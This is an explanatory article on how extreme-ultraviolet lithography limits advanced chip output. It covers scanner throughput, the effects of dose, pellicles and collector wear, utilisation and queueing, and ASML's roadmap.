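# How EUV lithography limits the output of advanced chips

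## How lithography limits the number of chips that can be made

Lithography is the step in chipmaking in which a machine called a scanner uses light to print a circuit pattern onto silicon. Makers of advanced processors and memory chips print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), close to the X-ray range. The Belgian research institute imec dates the first use of EUV in mass production to 2019. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV scanners in the world, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. Silicon for advanced chips has to pass through an EUV scanner many times, so the number of scanners and the amount of silicon each can process in a year limit how many advanced chips the world can make.

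People who forecast the growth of artificial intelligence care about this ceiling because AI processors and their memory depend on the same scanners. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel argued that ASML's output will become the main constraint on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of the advanced wafer supply the leading AI chip designers already take. ASML now expects its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

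### How a wafer becomes chips

A wafer is a thin, polished disc of silicon, usually 300 mm across, sliced from an ingot. A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of a chip side by side on the wafer, then saws them apart into pieces called dies. A wafer can hold anywhere from a few dozen to thousands of dies (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). A scanner processes whole wafers, however many dies they hold, so the industry measures a scanner's capacity in wafers and converts that figure into chips later.

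The fab builds the circuits up in layers, and each layer goes through much the same cycle. The fab deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A scanner then shines light onto a mask (also called a reticle), a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it onto the resist. In the more common kind of resist, the exposed areas become easier to dissolve. The fab bakes and develops the wafer, which washes those areas away and leaves a stencil, and reactive gases etch the film through the gaps. For some layers, the fab also fires ions into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts. It then strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer with a new film and a new mask. A modern chip has up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are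 made*.

The image of the mask covers only a small part of the wafer at a time. This area, called the field, is at most 26 by 33 mm on a standard EUV scanner. The scanner prints one field, shifts the wafer and prints the next, until it has covered the whole wafer. One complete pass is called an exposure. ASML bases the speed rating of one of its older models on 96 fields per wafer. Ninety-six full fields have a larger area than the wafer because the ones at the rim extend past its edge.

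The "wafers per hour" figure on a scanner's data sheet counts passes through the scanner. A wafer that needs twenty EUV exposures is counted twenty times before the fab finishes it, so anyone who reads the figure as finished wafers will overstate output twentyfold.

### Why the finest layers need EUV

The smallest feature that a scanner can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

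CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 depends on the details of the process and has a physical limit of 0.25, according to ASML.

The older technology, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses longer wavelengths. The best DUV scanners work at 193 nm and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, according to ASML, against 0.33 for a standard EUV scanner. A larger aperture gives finer resolution, but the wavelength of EUV light is about fourteen times shorter, which more than makes up for the smaller aperture. With k1 at its limit, the formula gives a resolution of about 36 nm for DUV and about 10 nm for standard EUV. Real processes stay somewhat above the limit. ASML quotes a resolution of 13 nm for its standard EUV scanners, which means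 a k1 of about 0.32. A newer type, High-NA EUV, raises the aperture to 0.55 and improves the resolution to 8 nm.

Fabs can get below the DUV limit without EUV by multi-patterning. They split a pattern that is too dense for one exposure across several masks, or add deposition and etching steps that multiply the lines already printed. Every additional step costs money and is another chance for something to go wrong. The main selling point of EUV is that a single exposure can replace the whole sequence. ASML has an interest in making this argument, but its customers make it too. Intel says it uses EUV extensively in its Intel 4 process to simplify production and improve yield, the share of chips that work. EUV also has a resolution limit. When a layer is too fine for one EUV exposure, the fab has to multi-pattern with EUV, which takes two or more exposures for that layer.

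Chipmakers use EUV only for the most critical layers of a chip, because most layers have larger features that DUV scanners can print. According to Patel, a "3 nm" wafer requires about 70 masks, of which about 20 are for EUV.

The "3 nm" here is the name of a process node, or generation of manufacturing process. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, calls its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2. Such names once matched a physical length on the transistor, but by Intel's account they stopped doing so in 1997. That is why ASML can sell scanners with a resolution of 13 nm for making "3 nm" chips. It is also why you can't determine from a node's name how many EUV exposures it takes.

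### Why wafers keep coming back

A fab cannot print all the EUV layers in one pass through the scanner, because each layer sits on top of the ones before it. Patel notes that the fab performs dozens of deposition, etching and cleaning steps between two EUV layers. The wafer goes through those steps on other machines and then queues for a scanner again.

Specialists in factory scheduling call this re-entrant flow. Its main consequence, as *Hybrid ASP-based multi-objective scheduling of semiconductor manufacturing processes (Extended version)* (2023) points out, is that wafers at different stages of production compete for the same machines. A wafer on its first EUV layer and a wafer on its nineteenth need time on the same scanners. Spare machines would ease the competition, but they are expensive. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017) lists lithography among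 a fab's usual bottlenecks and most capital-intensive processes. That paper covers lithography in general, but the point applies more strongly to EUV scanners, which cost $300 million to $400 million each, according to Patel.

Fabs usually state their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. US rules on chip subsidies use wafer starts per year, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023). Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML, so a fab's starts exceed its output while it is expanding. At a steady rate, the two roughly match, apart from scrapped wafers. The number of EUV exposures the scanners must then make each month is the number of starts multiplied by the exposures each wafer needs.

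### The output identity

Turned round, that relation gives the number of wafers that a given set of scanners can support:

wafers per year = scanners × rated wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × speed factor × utilisation ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

| Term | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | EUV scanners at work in production | machines |
| Rated wafers per hour | passes per hour that the maker specifies under stated test conditions | exposures per machine per hour |
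| 8,760 hours | length of a 365-day year | hours per year |
| Speed factor | actual speed while exposing, divided by rated speed | none (a ratio) |
| Utilisation | share of all hours in the year in which a scanner is exposing wafers | none (a ratio) |
| EUV exposures per wafer | passes through EUV scanners that one wafer needs from start to finish | exposures per wafer |

The speed factor is needed because a scanner's rating holds only under its test conditions. ASML rated the NXE:3400B, the older model with the 96 fields, at 125 wafers per hour or more at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). Dose is the light energy that the resist receives per unit of area. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* gives a later model's rating at 30 mJ/cm², so the two ratings are not directly comparable. If a layer needs a higher dose than the test assumed, the scanner must spend longer on each field,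 and the speed factor drops below 1.

Utilisation accounts for the hours in which a scanner exposes nothing, either because it is down for repair or because it has no wafer to expose. Makers often quote availability, which subtracts only the repair time and is therefore higher. A fab's count of the wafers a scanner exposed over a whole day already reflects both slow running and idle hours, so multiplying it by utilisation would subtract the idle time twice.

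As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company has 10 scanners, each rated at 200 wafers per hour, with a speed factor of 0.5 and a utilisation of 0.8. Its process takes 20 EUV exposures per wafer. Running at its rated speed all year, one scanner would make 200 × 8,760 = 1,752,000 exposures. The speed factor and utilisation reduce this to 700,800 exposures per tool-year. Ten scanners therefore make 7,008,000 exposures a year, enough for 350,400 wafers, or 29,200 a month.

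If the company then moves to a new node that takes 40 exposures per wafer, its scanners still make 7,008,000 exposures, but each wafer needs twice as many as before, so output falls to 175,200 wafers. To restore its earlier output, the company would need ten more scanners or twice as many exposures from the ones it has.

Because the terms are multiplied together, their errors compound. An estimate that is 10% too high on both speed and utilisation comes out 21% too high on wafers. For a worldwide figure, the last term also depends on an assumed mix of wafers, because memory makers use EUV too and different products need different numbers of exposures.

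AnandTech's *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019* gives ASML's rule of thumb that each EUV layer requires one scanner for about every 45,000 wafer starts per month. By that rule, a fab with 45,000 starts a month and 20 single-exposure EUV layers would need 20 scanners. Each scanner would make 540,000 exposures a year, or an average of about 62 an hour, around the clock. If ASML had the NXE:3400B in mind, that is about half the rated speed, so ASML seems to have planned on scanners averaging about half their rating in practice.

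### Three meanings of maximum output

Claims about the "maximum" number of advanced wafers can differ severalfold and still be correct, because they use the word to mean different things. The rated ceiling is the number of wafers the scanners would produce if they all ran at their rated speed for every hour of the year, which means a speed factor and utilisation of 1. With 20 exposures per wafer again, the invented company has a rated ceiling of 876,000 wafers. No real fab reaches its rated ceiling, because scanners need maintenance and many layers need more light than the test conditions assume.

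The practical ceiling, based on the speed and utilisation that well-run fabs can keep up, is 350,400 wafers for the same company. Economists define industrial capacity in much the same way. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* is meant to measure "sustainable maximum output", which allows for normal downtime and a realistic work schedule and assumes that the plant has enough inputs. Multiplying a scanner's best daily output by 365 would not meet this definition, because no fab could sustain that pace.

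Actual output is what the fabs make, and it can be well below the practical ceiling. The company might produce 250,000 wafers because its customers ordered no more, or because it ran short of etching machines. The ceiling can be tested against production records, because output should not stay above it for long. If a fab reports output above the ceiling year after year, at least one number in the calculation must be wrong.

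Actual output can be lower than this ceiling, because the identity includes only scanners and holds only if there are enough other machines, buildings, staff and orders. It also counts the world's scanners as one pool, but they belong to rival companies, and an idle machine at one firm does nothing for a shortage at another. ASML takes each EUV scanner apart for shipping, and by Patel's account putting it back together and testing it at the customer's site takes many months, so a scanner that leaves the factory in December adds nothing to that year's wafers. ASML also raises the ceiling by upgrading scanners already in fabs to make them faster, while a new node with more EUV exposures per wafer lowers it.

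## How fast an EUV scanner can run

The NXE:3800E, ASML's current standard EUV scanner, is rated at 220 wafers per hour, or 230 with the latest upgrade. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) lists the test conditions for the 220 rating: 96 full fields per wafer, a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the source. A layer that needs twice that dose still runs at more than half the rated speed, because the scanner spends only part of its time exposing wafers.

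### The time one wafer takes

At 220 wafers per hour, each wafer takes 16.4 seconds. The scanner lights one narrow strip of the mask at a time, and the optics shrink that strip fourfold on its way to the wafer. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, 2021) gives the strip's size on the mask as about 11 cm by 1 cm. The mask and wafer move in step, so the strip sweeps across the whole field. The light then goes off while the stage, the moving table that holds the wafer, lines up the next field. After the last field, the scanner swaps in a new wafer. It has two stages and can measure one wafer while it exposes another, which keeps most of the measuring out of the 16.4 seconds.

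The time per wafer is therefore:

time per wafer = fixed overhead + number of fields × (scan time + turnaround time)

Dividing 3,600 by this time in seconds gives wafers per hour. Only the scan time depends on the light. Dose is energy per unit of area, so:

scan time = dose × field area ÷ light power at the wafer

Scan time is proportional to the dose and inversely proportional to the power. This no longer holds at very low doses, where the stages reach their top speed and more power can't shorten the scan. The formula also leaves out the few extra millimetres that the strip travels to clear the edge of the field.

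A full field of 26 by 33 mm has an area of 8.58 cm². Exposing it at 30 mJ/cm² takes 0.257 joules, and exposing 96 fields takes 24.7 joules, enough to warm a teaspoon of water by a little over one degree Celsius.

### From the tin plasma to the wafer

Delivering 24.7 joules in 16.4 seconds takes an average of 1.5 watts. ASML needs a light source of more than 500 watts to get that much power to the wafer.

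An EUV scanner's light comes from droplets of molten tin, which a generator shoots through a vacuum chamber. A first laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser turns the disc into a plasma hot enough to emit light at 13.5 nm. The sources that van de Kerkhof and colleagues described in 2021 did this 50,000 times a second, producing about 5 millijoules of EUV light each time, or 250 watts. The laser driving them had a power of more than 20 kilowatts, so roughly 1% of the laser power became usable light.

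The collector, a large curved mirror, gathers this light and sends it to a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the scanner. ASML quotes source power at this point. From there, only mirrors direct the light, because every material, including glass, absorbs EUV. Air would absorb it too, so the scanner runs at near-vacuum, with a trace of hydrogen that helps keep the mirrors clean.

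The mirrors also absorb a lot of light. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four mirrors that shape the light before the mask and six that project the image onto the wafer. If each reflects 65%, the ten together pass 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%. The mask is also a mirror, and including it lowers the figure to about 0.9%. Shintake has a reason to stress the losses because he is proposing a design with fewer mirrors, but the ASML engineers report similar ones. They put the power at the mask at 50 watts out of 250, close to the 45 watts that four mirrors at 65% would pass. Shintake also estimates that generating the light takes about a megawatt of electricity, of which one or two watts reach the wafer as EUV.

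### How the 16 seconds divide

ASML's ratings for an earlier model, the NXE:3400C, allow an estimate of how much of the time per wafer is spent on exposure, which its specifications do not list separately. ASML rated the scanner at a minimum of 170 wafers per hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm², or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. The mechanics are the same at both doses, so the extra 5.5 seconds must be spent delivering the extra 10 mJ/cm². At that rate, exposure at 30 mJ/cm² takes about 16.5 seconds, and the remaining 10 seconds or so do not depend on the dose.

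At 20 mJ/cm², the result implies a scan time of 0.11 seconds per field, which fits the report by van de Kerkhof and colleagues at ASML that the light typically stays on for about 0.1 seconds. It also implies that 1.5 watts reached the wafer during a scan, or 0.6% of the output of a 250-watt source. This is slightly below the 0.9% that the mirrors alone would pass, as expected given the scanner's other losses.

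The split of the ten seconds between turnarounds and wafer swaps is less clear, though only the total matters for estimating the effect of dose. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues write that the light goes off for several milliseconds between fields, which would add up to less than a second over 96 fields. That seems short for a stage that has to change direction each time.

The NXE:3800E gets its speed from faster wafer stages, a new wafer handler and a higher-power source, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*. Hummler, the lead system engineer for ASML's last three generations of light source, attributes the rise in power to a better droplet generator, a stronger laser, an improved collector and better control of the plasma. If 0.6% of 500 watts reaches the wafer, or 3 watts, exposure takes about 8.2 seconds. That leaves roughly 8 seconds of overhead, including the turnarounds.

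The model's launch speed also implies an overhead of about 8 seconds per wafer. Maas and colleagues expected ASML to introduce the scanner with a 400-watt source, and the first one ran at 195 wafers per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. Going from 195 to 220 wafers per hour saves 2.1 seconds per wafer. If all of that came from raising the power from 400 to 500 watts, exposure takes 8.4 seconds at the higher power, which leaves 8 seconds of overhead. The power figures are round, and the upgrade may have changed more than the source power, so the close agreement is partly luck. An overhead of 6 to 10 seconds would be plausible.

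### What a higher dose costs

With 8 seconds of overhead, an NXE:3800E with a rating of 220 wafers per hour would slow down as follows.

| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Energy per wafer (J) | Exposure time (s) | Total time (s) | Wafers per hour | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.7 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 220 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 32.9 | 11.2 | 19.2 | 188 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 41.2 | 13.9 | 21.9 | 164 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 49.4 | 16.7 | 24.7 | 146 | 0.66 |
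| 80 | 65.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 119 | 0.54 |

At 60 mJ/cm², twice the test dose, the scanner still runs at about two thirds of its rated speed, or 146 wafers per hour. That estimate would fall to 135 if the overhead were 6 seconds and rise to 158 if it were 10 seconds. Halving the rated speed would give 110, which is too low under any reasonable assumption about the overhead.

Different layers of the same chip need different doses, so a scanner's overall speed depends on its average time per wafer. If half the exposures use 30 mJ/cm² and half use 60, that average is 20.5 seconds, or 175 wafers per hour. Averaging the two speeds, 220 and 146 wafers per hour, would give 183, which is too high.

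### Why finer features need more light

Light arrives as photons, and at low doses there are so few that chance matters. An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts of energy, about 14 times as much as a photon from the best DUV scanners, as Shintake points out. The same dose therefore contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. At 30 mJ/cm², about 20 EUV photons fall on each square nanometre.

A random count of N photons typically varies by about √N, so the relative variation is 1/√N. If the resist absorbs a fifth of the light (an illustrative figure), it absorbs about 2,750 photons over the area of a square hole 26 nm wide, and that count typically varies by 1.9%. A hole half as wide has a quarter of the area, so the count falls to about 690 photons and varies by 3.8%.

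A variation of a few percent matters because a chip has an enormous number of holes. Shintake cites a failure rate below 3 in 100 billion contacts (the small holes that connect the transistors to the wiring) as the requirement for producing logic chips in volume. To meet it, a fab has to allow for dips of six or seven times the typical variation. Such a dip would leave the wider hole with about 12% too little light and the narrower one with about 25% too little, which may be enough to keep the narrower hole closed. Making the narrower hole as safe as the wider one by raising the dose alone would take four times the light, or 120 mJ/cm².

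Instead of raising the dose, fabs can use a resist that absorbs more of the light, and designers can relax the tightest patterns. Randomness also comes from the resist's molecules, which are unevenly spread, and from the electrons that each photon releases, which wander a little before they react. More light can't fully correct for either. The calculation shows why the dose tends to go up as features shrink, but it does not predict the dose for any particular layer.

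### What is known about production doses

Chipmakers rarely disclose the doses they use in production, so the evidence is indirect, and the best of it may be the doses at which ASML rates its scanners' speed. ASML rated the NXE:3400B at 20 mJ/cm², the NXE:3400C at both 20 and 30, and the next two models at 30. A newer High-NA scanner, the EXE:5200B, has a rating at 50 mJ/cm², according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A lower test dose gives a scanner a higher speed rating, so ASML would have had little reason to raise it unless its customers were using more light. That suggests production doses are at least 30 mJ/cm² for current models, and perhaps around 50 for the finest layers.

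*Fundamental Understanding of Exposure and Process Chemistry for Enhanced Lithography and Stability* (2025) describes laboratory tests on metal-oxide resists, a newer class of resist, using equipment at imec. The researchers used a dose of 35 mJ/cm², which left half the resist's thickness after development. They exposed the whole test area evenly and printed no pattern, but a fab has to choose its dose by how well the pattern prints, so the production dose for the same material could be quite different.

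xLight, a company that hopes to supply fabs with more powerful EUV sources, also argues in its slides that dose depends on feature size and that source power drives productivity. Both points agree with the physics, but xLight's business depends on them, so its slides are weak evidence for any particular number. A dose of 60 mJ/cm² is a reasonable case to test a forecast against. Nobody has shown that it is the industry average.

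### Pellicles and ageing mirrors

A pellicle also reduces the light that reaches the wafer. It is a thin film stretched in front of the mask to keep particles off it. A particle on the mask can print a defect in every field, while one on the pellicle is out of focus and does much less harm. Because an EUV mask reflects light, the light crosses the pellicle twice, so a pellicle that transmits 90% in one pass lets through only 81% in total.

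With 8 seconds of overhead per wafer, that film would slow the NXE:3800E from 220 to about 196 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm², and from 146 to 126 at 60 mJ/cm². Older pellicles blocked more light. One that ASML tested in 2018 transmitted 83%, according to CDRinfo's *SPIE* (2018), and would slow today's scanner to about 179 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm². ASML's headline demonstration that year, 140 wafers per hour on an NXE:3400B, was done without a pellicle.

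ASML's current pellicle transmits just over 90% of the light and withstands a 380-watt source, Tom's Hardware reports. Carbon nanotube pellicles transmit up to 97% and tolerate more heat, which will matter as sources get stronger. A 97% pellicle would lower the scanner's output by only 7 wafers per hour, from 220 to 213. Some fabs may prefer to run without a pellicle. *Plasma-assisted Discharges and Charging in EUV-induced Plasma* (2020) notes that EUV scanners support pellicles, but examines how to keep particles off the mask without one.

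The collector sits closest to the plasma, and tin debris gradually dulls it. Maas and colleagues give the speed of the NXE:3800E with a clean collector but no rate of decline, so the average loss over a collector's life is hard to estimate. If the collector lost a tenth of its reflectivity, the speed would drop to about 208 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² and 135 at 60. A more reflective collector let ASML run an NXE:3600D, which is rated at 160 wafers per hour, at 185 in its own factory.

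These losses multiply. A scanner whose collector has lost a tenth of its reflectivity would process about 116 wafers per hour when printing a 60 mJ/cm² layer through a pellicle with 90% transmission. That is a speed factor of 0.53, not counting idle time.

### The scanners in use and on the roadmap

The table lists, as of late 2026, ASML's scanners with a numerical aperture of 0.33. The test dose is 30 mJ/cm² for the models that run at up to 220 wafers per hour, and presumably for the others. If ASML raises the test dose again, the planned speeds will not be comparable with today's.

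| Scanner | Rated wafers per hour | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C | 135 | in fabs |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | in fabs |
| NXE:3800E at launch | 195 | first delivered in 2024 |
| NXE:3800E at full specification | 220 | shipping by mid-2025 |
| NXE:3800E with upgrade | 230 | available since April 2026 |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | shipments planned from 2027 |
| NXE:4200G | 300 or more | in development, for 2029 to 2031 |
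| NXE:4200H | 330 or more | in development, for 2032 or 2033 |
| NXE:4600 | 400 or more | in research, for about 2031 or later |

Three of the rows are for the same model, the NXE:3800E. ASML delivered the first of these scanners at 195 wafers per hour and promised an upgrade. By July 2025 it had upgraded many of them to 220 at customers' sites and was shipping new ones that ran at that speed, according to ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025). On an investor call in April 2026, ASML (2026) offered every owner of the model an upgrade of another 10 wafers per hour. Estimating output from a count of scanners by model therefore also requires knowing which upgrades they have had.

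Upgrades can be the quickest way to add capacity. ASML (2026) said in July that many upgrades now consist largely of software and take up little machine time. Going from 220 to 230 wafers an hour adds 4.5%, so upgrading a hundred scanners adds as much rated capacity as four or five new ones would. Faster new models have a similar effect. ASML expected its leading customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024, from about the same number of machines.

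How much an upgrade raises a scanner's output in a fab depends on whether it speeds up the mechanics or strengthens the light. Going from 220 to 230 wafers per hour saves 0.7 seconds per wafer at the test dose. At 60 mJ/cm², twice that dose, the saving is still 0.7 seconds if it comes entirely from faster mechanics, and the scanner gains about 4 wafers per hour. If it comes entirely from stronger light, the saving doubles along with the exposure time, and the scanner gains about 9 wafers per hour.

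In April 2026, ASML raised the specification of its next model, the NXE:3800F, from 250 to 260 wafers per hour and planned first shipments for 2027 and full volume for 2028. AlphaSense's *ASML Holding NV Earnings* (2026), a summary of ASML's October results call, puts the launch in early 2027.

The faster models planned for later depend on a stronger light source. In February 2026, ASML announced that it had run a source at 1,000 watts. Its engineers doubled the number of tin droplets to about 100,000 a second and shaped each one with two small laser bursts instead of the one used in current machines, according to a Reuters story carried by CGTN, *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026). Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for the source, said the system met the requirements it would face at a customer's site. Van Gerven calls it a proof of concept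 in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026), and no customer can buy a scanner with it yet.

ASML says the new source will allow about 330 wafers per hour, but the dates given for this vary. Teun van Gogh, who runs the NXE line, told Reuters that customers should reach that speed by the end of the decade. On its April results call, ASML said the start of the next decade, and in a video interview released with those results (ASML, 2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet said 2031. The roadmap in Tom's Hardware puts the first model rated at 330 wafers per hour in 2032 or 2033. It puts the 300-wafer NXE:4200G in 2030 or 2031, a year later than *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* (Mujtaba, 2026) does.

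The record of the NXE:3800E is a reason to favour the later dates. In 2023, ASML planned to introduce the scanner at the end of that year and advertised at least 220 wafers per hour. The first one arrived in March 2024 at 195 wafers per hour, and new ones did not ship at 220 until around the middle of 2025, about a year and a half after the planned introduction. A forecast for 2028 should use 230 wafers per hour for most new scanners delivered up to now and 260 for a growing share of later ones, and should leave out 330.

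To reach 330 wafers per hour, ASML must shorten the overhead as well as increase source power. Mujtaba puts the increase in source power at 66%, which implies that current sources run at about 600 watts. At the test dose, that increase would cut the NXE:3800E's exposure time from 8.4 to 5.0 seconds per wafer. With the overhead still at 8 seconds, the scanner would process about 275 wafers per hour, or 295 if current sources run at 500 watts. At 330 wafers per hour, each wafer takes 10.9 seconds, so ASML would also have to cut the overhead to between 6 and 7 seconds. Van Gerven reports that source power will no longer limit throughput, and that ASML projects an eventual 400 to 500 wafers per hour. At 500, each wafer would take 7.2 seconds in total, which is less than the current overhead.

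Fabs may also use some of the additional light to print finer features instead of running faster. With the 1,000-watt source and 6 seconds of overhead, a scanner rated at 330 wafers per hour would process about 225 per hour at 60 mJ/cm². That is well above the 146 that the NXE:3800E would process at this dose, but close to its current rate at 30 mJ/cm². If the layers of the 2030s need twice the light, the new source will mostly keep scanners from slowing down.

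## How much of that speed a factory gets over a year

A scanner that made 220 exposures an hour around the clock would make 1.93 million in a year. In 2022, the last full year that can be calculated from ASML's published totals, the average EUV scanner made about 340,000 exposures, or 39 an hour. The models in use that year were rated at 112 to 160 wafers per hour, so the fleet averaged between a quarter and a third of its rated speed. Repairs explain only a small part of the gap, because by then the scanners were able to run almost 90% of the time.

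### How fabs account for a machine's time

The E10 standard from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, divides all of a machine's time into six states.

| State | Typical use of the time on an EUV scanner |
|---|---|
| Productive | exposing production wafers, including any that need printing again |
| Standby | ready to run, but without wafers, a mask or an operator |
| Engineering | experiments for new processes or products |
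| Scheduled downtime | planned maintenance, replacement of worn parts, test runs |
| Unscheduled downtime | breakdowns and repairs |
| Non-scheduled time | installation, upgrades, closure of the fab |

In these terms, availability is the share of the year a scanner spends in the productive, standby and engineering states, and utilisation is the share it spends in the productive state only. A scanner with 90% availability that spends 10% of the year waiting for wafers and 5% on experiments has a utilisation of 75%.

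Two companies can report different availabilities for the same machine because E10 also has a version of the measure that excludes non-scheduled time from the total. In that version, a week spent on an upgrade doesn't lower the figure, so an estimate of a year's output has to subtract that week separately.

A companion standard, E79, defines overall equipment effectiveness (OEE), which compares a machine's good output with what it would produce at full speed around the clock:

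OEE = availability × operational efficiency × rate efficiency × quality efficiency

Operational efficiency is the share of available time that is productive, so multiplying it by availability gives utilisation. Rate efficiency equals the speed factor if the machine's full speed is defined as its rated throughput. Quality efficiency is the share of exposures that count towards a good wafer. The output identity leaves out quality efficiency, so it slightly overstates output unless the number of exposures per wafer includes repeats.

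### Where the hours go

Cleaning or replacing a tin-coated collector stops the scanner. Chen's forum post *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day*, from around 2020, put this downtime at a few days every couple of weeks. ASML redesigned the scanner to shorten the job. *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) reports that replacing a faulty mirror took 48 hours on older machines and 8 to 10 hours on the NXE:3400C. At one replacement every two weeks, cutting the job from 48 hours to 9 would reduce this downtime from 14% of the year to less than 3%, even if no part lasted longer. However, Chen gives no source for the interval, and today's collectors may last much longer.

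Each scanner's output also depends on the track, a connected machine that coats wafers with resist before exposure and bakes and develops them afterwards. When either machine stops, the other soon has to stop too. If the scanner is available 93% of the time and the track 97%, and they fail independently, both are available at once only about 90% of the time. A scanner that can expose 220 wafers an hour will also run below that rate if the track cannot deliver them fast enough.

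Wafers move through the fab in lots of up to 25. At 16.4 seconds per wafer, a full lot takes just under seven minutes, and the next lot may need a different mask. If the scanner changed masks after every lot and each change took 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), it would lose about 7% of its output. Fabs can avoid some changes by running several lots of the same layer in a row. This is easier for a memory maker that produces a few chips in huge volumes than for a contract chipmaker with hundreds of customers.

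Masks also need cleaning, after every 10,000 wafers according to Chen. A scanner that exposes 1,500 wafers a day through one mask reaches that number in about a week, then has to wait while the mask is cleaned unless the fab has a spare. Pellicles reduce the problem by keeping particles off the mask. TSMC makes its own, and AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that between 2019 and 2023 TSMC made them last four times as long and cut particle contamination on its masks by 90%.

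Some exposures never contribute to a finished chip. After developing a lot, the fab measures a sample of the wafers. If the pattern is out of place or the lines have the wrong width, it strips off the resist and prints the layer again, which is called rework. This saves the wafer, because nothing has been etched yet, but it takes a second exposure. Fabs also run test wafers to check that the scanner is still in focus and aligned. If rework and test wafers made up 5% of exposures, a scanner that made 500,000 exposures a year would have 475,000 left for production.

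Engineering time is harder to estimate from outside. Process engineers need scanner time to develop a node years before it goes on sale, and a company developing its next node in the same fab as its current one has to take that time from production.

### Why fabs do not load scanners fully

With machines this expensive, a fab might be expected to keep every scanner busy for every minute that it is fit to run. The trouble is that wafers arrive unevenly. Several lots may turn up within minutes of each other, and then none for an hour. The scanner can't make up for the idle hour later, and the busier it is on average, the longer each queue takes to clear. An approximation that the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961 gives the average wait at a single machine:

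average wait = V × u ÷ (1 − u) × t

Here u is the loading, the share of available time in which the machine is busy, and t is the average time it needs per lot. V measures variability. It is 0 if processing times and the gaps between arrivals never vary, and 1 if both follow the exponential distribution, a standard model of random events. As u approaches 1, the term u ÷ (1 − u) grows without limit.

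Breakdowns raise V a great deal. Suppose a lot takes 10 minutes, the scanner is able to run 90% of the time, and repairs take 8 hours on average. With random arrivals and repair times, V is about 4.8, because a lot that arrives during a long repair may have dozens of others ahead of it. The time per lot, averaged over breakdowns, rises to 11.1 minutes. The table compares this scanner with one that never breaks down and has a V of 1.

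| Loading | Wait per visit, no breakdowns | Wait per visit, with breakdowns | Total wait over 20 EUV exposures, with breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 54 minutes | 0.7 days |
| 70% | 23 minutes | 2.1 hours | 1.7 days |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 3.6 hours | 3.0 days |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 8.0 hours | 6.7 days |
| 95% | 3.2 hours | 17.0 hours | 14.1 days |

Going from 90% to 95% adds less than 6% to the scanner's output and more than a week to the time each wafer takes to finish. The extra week ties up money in unfinished wafers, keeps customers waiting, and gives any unnoticed fault time to spread to more lots, so at some point the extra output is not worth the delay.

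How heavily a fab can load its scanners depends on how many of them share the queue. If ten of these scanners can take any lot, one breakdown no longer blocks every lot, and a standard extension of the formula gives an average wait of about 36 minutes at 90% loading and 90 minutes at 95%. A large fab can therefore load its scanners more heavily than a small one.

Sharing works only if different scanners place their patterns in almost exactly the same position. ASML has tightened its specification for this from 1.5 nm on the NXE:3400C to 0.9 nm on the NXE:3800E, according to Maas and colleagues. A fab may still prefer to keep a wafer's most critical layers on one scanner, and would then lose part of the benefit of sharing.

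### How availability has improved

In December 2019, ASML said its EUV scanners were available about 75% of the time on average over 13 weeks, Cutress reports. Frequent updates to the machines took up about ten percentage points, and customers who postponed them got about 85%. Because the same scanners can yield either number, it helps to know what an availability figure includes before using it.

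A few months later, at a conference in early 2020, ASML gave an average approaching 85%, with the best tenth of scanners at 90%, according to the trade site SemiWiki. The new average probably excludes updates, since the earlier average that included them was 75%. By the 2022 conference, the average was a little under 90%. SemiWiki reported, after talking to Mike Lercel of ASML, that the NXE:3600D, then the newest model, reached about 93%, close to the 95% or so of DUV scanners.

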